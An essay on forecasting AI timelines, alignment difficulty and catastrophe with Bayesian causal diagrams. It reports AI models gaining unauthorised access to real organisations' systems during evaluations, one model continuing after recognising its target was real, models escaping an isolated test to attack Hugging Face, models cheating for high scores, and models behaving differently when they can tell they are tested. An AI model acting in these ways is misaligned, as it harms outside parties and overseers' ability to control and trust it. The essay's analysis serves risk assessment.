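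If another shared cause remains, the friend's timelines can still change slightly. If a sudden jump would make both short timelines and hard alignment more probable, news that alignment looks harder is evidence for a jump, and his credence in T rises from 0.80 to 0.81. If productive research instead shortens timelines and makes alignment easier, the same news lowers his credence in T to 0.79.

A larger problem, on the ill-defined-cause view, is that GPT-6.1 Astra is a deep learning model, so its behaviour may show little about how hard it would be to align AI from another paradigm. The base calculation applied the ratio of 2 whether or not scaling suffices. Suppose instead that the tests are informative about alignment only if scaling suffices, and that the result was equally probable whether or not it does. Then S and T stay at 0.50, and D rises to 0.5 × 0.57 + 0.5 × 0.60, or about 0.59.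 The slip in timelines disappears, and so does about half of the rise in D.

### An incident with two possible causes

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

Misalignment and misconfiguration are separate possible causes of the incident, which makes the incident a collider. Suppose the two are independent and each has a prior probability of 20%. An incident occurs 50% of the time when only one is present, 75% of the time when both are, and never when neither is.

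| Model misaligned | Test misconfigured | Probability | Chance of an incident | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Yes | No | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| No | Yes | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| No | No | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.19, and misaligned models account for 0.11 of it. News of the incident therefore raises the probability of misalignment from 20% to 0.11/0.19, or 58%. If investigators then confirm the misconfiguration, only the first and third rows remain, and the probability drops to 0.03/0.11, or 27%. The misconfiguration explains away most of the increase, but the probability stays above 20% because a misaligned model is more likely to cause an incident even in a misconfigured test. If the chance of an incident in a misconfigured test were 50% with or without misalignment, the probability of misalignment would return to 20%.

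The fall in the probability of misalignment from 58% to 27% assumes that a misaligned model could cause an incident in a properly closed test. If it couldn't, the incident alone would prove that the test was misconfigured. The probability of misalignment would then rise directly from 20% to 27%, and confirming the misconfiguration wouldn't change it. The assumption is plausible, since Anthropic contrasts its own case with one in which OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

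Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models' instructions had led them to believe, wrongly, that everything they could reach was a simulation. But the three models responded differently to evidence to the contrary. The oldest continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. If a misaligned model is twice as likely as an aligned one to continue, and half as likely to stop, the 27% probability of misalignment rises to 43% for the oldest model and falls to 16% for the newest. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

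To connect the incident with D, suppose the models have a 30% chance of being misaligned if alignment is hard and 10% if it isn't. The reader's credence in D rises from 0.50 to 0.62 when she hears about the incident, then falls to 0.52 when she hears about the misconfiguration. Her credence in C rises from 0.233 to 0.27 and then falls to 0.24, while her timelines barely change.

In October, Anthropic described other unintended actions by its models, during internal use as well as evaluations, in a report summarised by AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The July misconfiguration can't explain actions that happened outside the setup it affected, so each of those needs its own assessment. Anthropic also said in July that it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

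An incident can also affect catastrophe directly if it makes people take precautions. In the example, precautions that removed just 3% of the remaining risk would leave C no higher than before the incident. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Zack Korman tells Shapira that he expects security failures to give humanity many chances to learn and to stop dangerous development. Shapira doubts that anyone would be in a position to stop the AI companies.

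A second shared cause might be haste. Hurried companies probably make more mistakes in their tests and bring transformative AI closer. Suppose the probability of haste is 0.5, and the probability of misconfiguration is 0.3 with haste and 0.1 without it. Confirming the misconfiguration reassures the friend about the models, but it also raises the probability of haste to 0.75. If his probability of short timelines is 0.9 with haste and 0.7 without it, his credence in T rises from 0.80 to 0.85.

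Misalignment is the poorly defined cause in this case. Anthropic says that the line between operational failure and misalignment isn't perfectly sharp. Someone who counts bad judgement about limits as misalignment, even without any hidden goal, might start at 40%, then move to 79% after the incident and 50% after the confirmation. She could end at 50% and the reader at 27% even if they agreed about everything the models did.

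### How forecasters responded

The July incidents had little effect on the timelines of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expected AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. The biggest single reason they gave was a new METR report. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

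Lifland's median had been about 2030. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, quotes him as also being very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. He thus changed his timelines and his near-term concern together, but this doesn't require a change in D. The November update argues that companies are not on track to align such a system and that China could probably steal the method for training it. Both are reasons to think that too little time remains. The group also recommends a pause, which makes sense only if later arrival would itself make people safer.

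Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His estimate of takeover risk appears in the title of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. If a takeover requires such a system, the two figures imply a risk of about 30% once it exists, though they may not rest on the same assumptions. Someone who kept that 30% but gave superintelligence only a 5% chance of arriving within a year would put next year's risk at 1.5%. A different view of timing can therefore account for most of a large change in near-term risk.

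thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, "except for the timing". But Christiano also offers evidence about alignment. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he argues that training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. For timelines, he relies on different evidence. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he pointed to a surge of AI results in mathematics in October and asked what would happen if machine learning research advanced in the same way.

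Mowshowitz changed his mind much less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he says he made only minor updates on METR's report because he had already believed what the companies said about their own progress. Those statements had screened off most of the report for him. He gives a somewhat less than 50% chance that AI will be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that he was already shortening his timelines when Christiano's interview gave him further reason to do so. An outsider should not count METR, the AI Futures Project, Christiano and Häggström as four independent sources of evidence, since the later opinions rest partly on the earlier ones.

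In a debate, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about both timing and alignment, and settling the first disagreement would not settle the second. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo gives more than 50%, and Erdil about 20%, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. On alignment, they disagreed about how well future AIs will treat people and whether the mostly pleasant behaviour of current AIs is good evidence of this.

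### Observations that would tell the diagrams apart

A deliberate delay would give evidence about the direct effect of time. If extra time helps, a company that pauses should afterwards have better alignment results than a similar company that carried on, when their models are equally capable. OpenAI's experience in the autumn is only a weak test. GPT-6.2 Astra was good enough for the company to release, but its results were mostly no better than those of GPT-6 Astra, and there was no comparable company that didn't pause. A longer pause might also allow work that can't be done in seven weeks.

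Researchers could look for another shared cause by measuring alignment progress alongside capability progress. METR's estimate covers only capability progress. If the two speed up and slow down together across companies while the methods stay the same, research productivity is a plausible link between T and D. Researchers could test for the effect of jumps by comparing one large capability gain with several small gains with the same total. If alignment methods fail more often after the large gain, a jump makes alignment harder, though its effect on timelines would need separate evidence.

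To measure the effect of S on D, researchers would have to build a system that learns in a substantially different way from present models, match it with a deep learning model of equal ability, and give both the same alignment tests. If the new system is consistently harder to align, the reader was right to give D a higher probability when scaling doesn't suffice. If it is easier, she should swap the two values. No difference would suggest that S has little to do with D, and that a benchmark score should change her estimate of catastrophe mainly through timelines.

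Incidents are easier to investigate, because the developer can repeat the evaluation with the configuration corrected. In the example, a misaligned model causes an incident in half of such tests and an aligned one never does. One repetition without an incident would lower the probability of misalignment from 27% to 16%, and a second, independent one would lower it to 9%. A new incident would show that the misconfiguration was not the whole explanation. Repetitions without an incident are weaker evidence of alignment if the model can tell that it is being tested.

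Forecasters can test whether S is clear enough to use by recording their probabilities before the next result. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both harnesses, so forecasters could write down how probable a given pair of scores would be if larger models alone suffice, if deep learning needs additions, and if AI needs a new paradigm. If people who accept the same definitions arrive at similar likelihood ratios, and those ratios predict new results well, then S is precise enough for its role in the base diagram. If they can't agree even on whether a higher score would count for or against S, they should leave S out and forecast T and D from evidence that bears on each directly.
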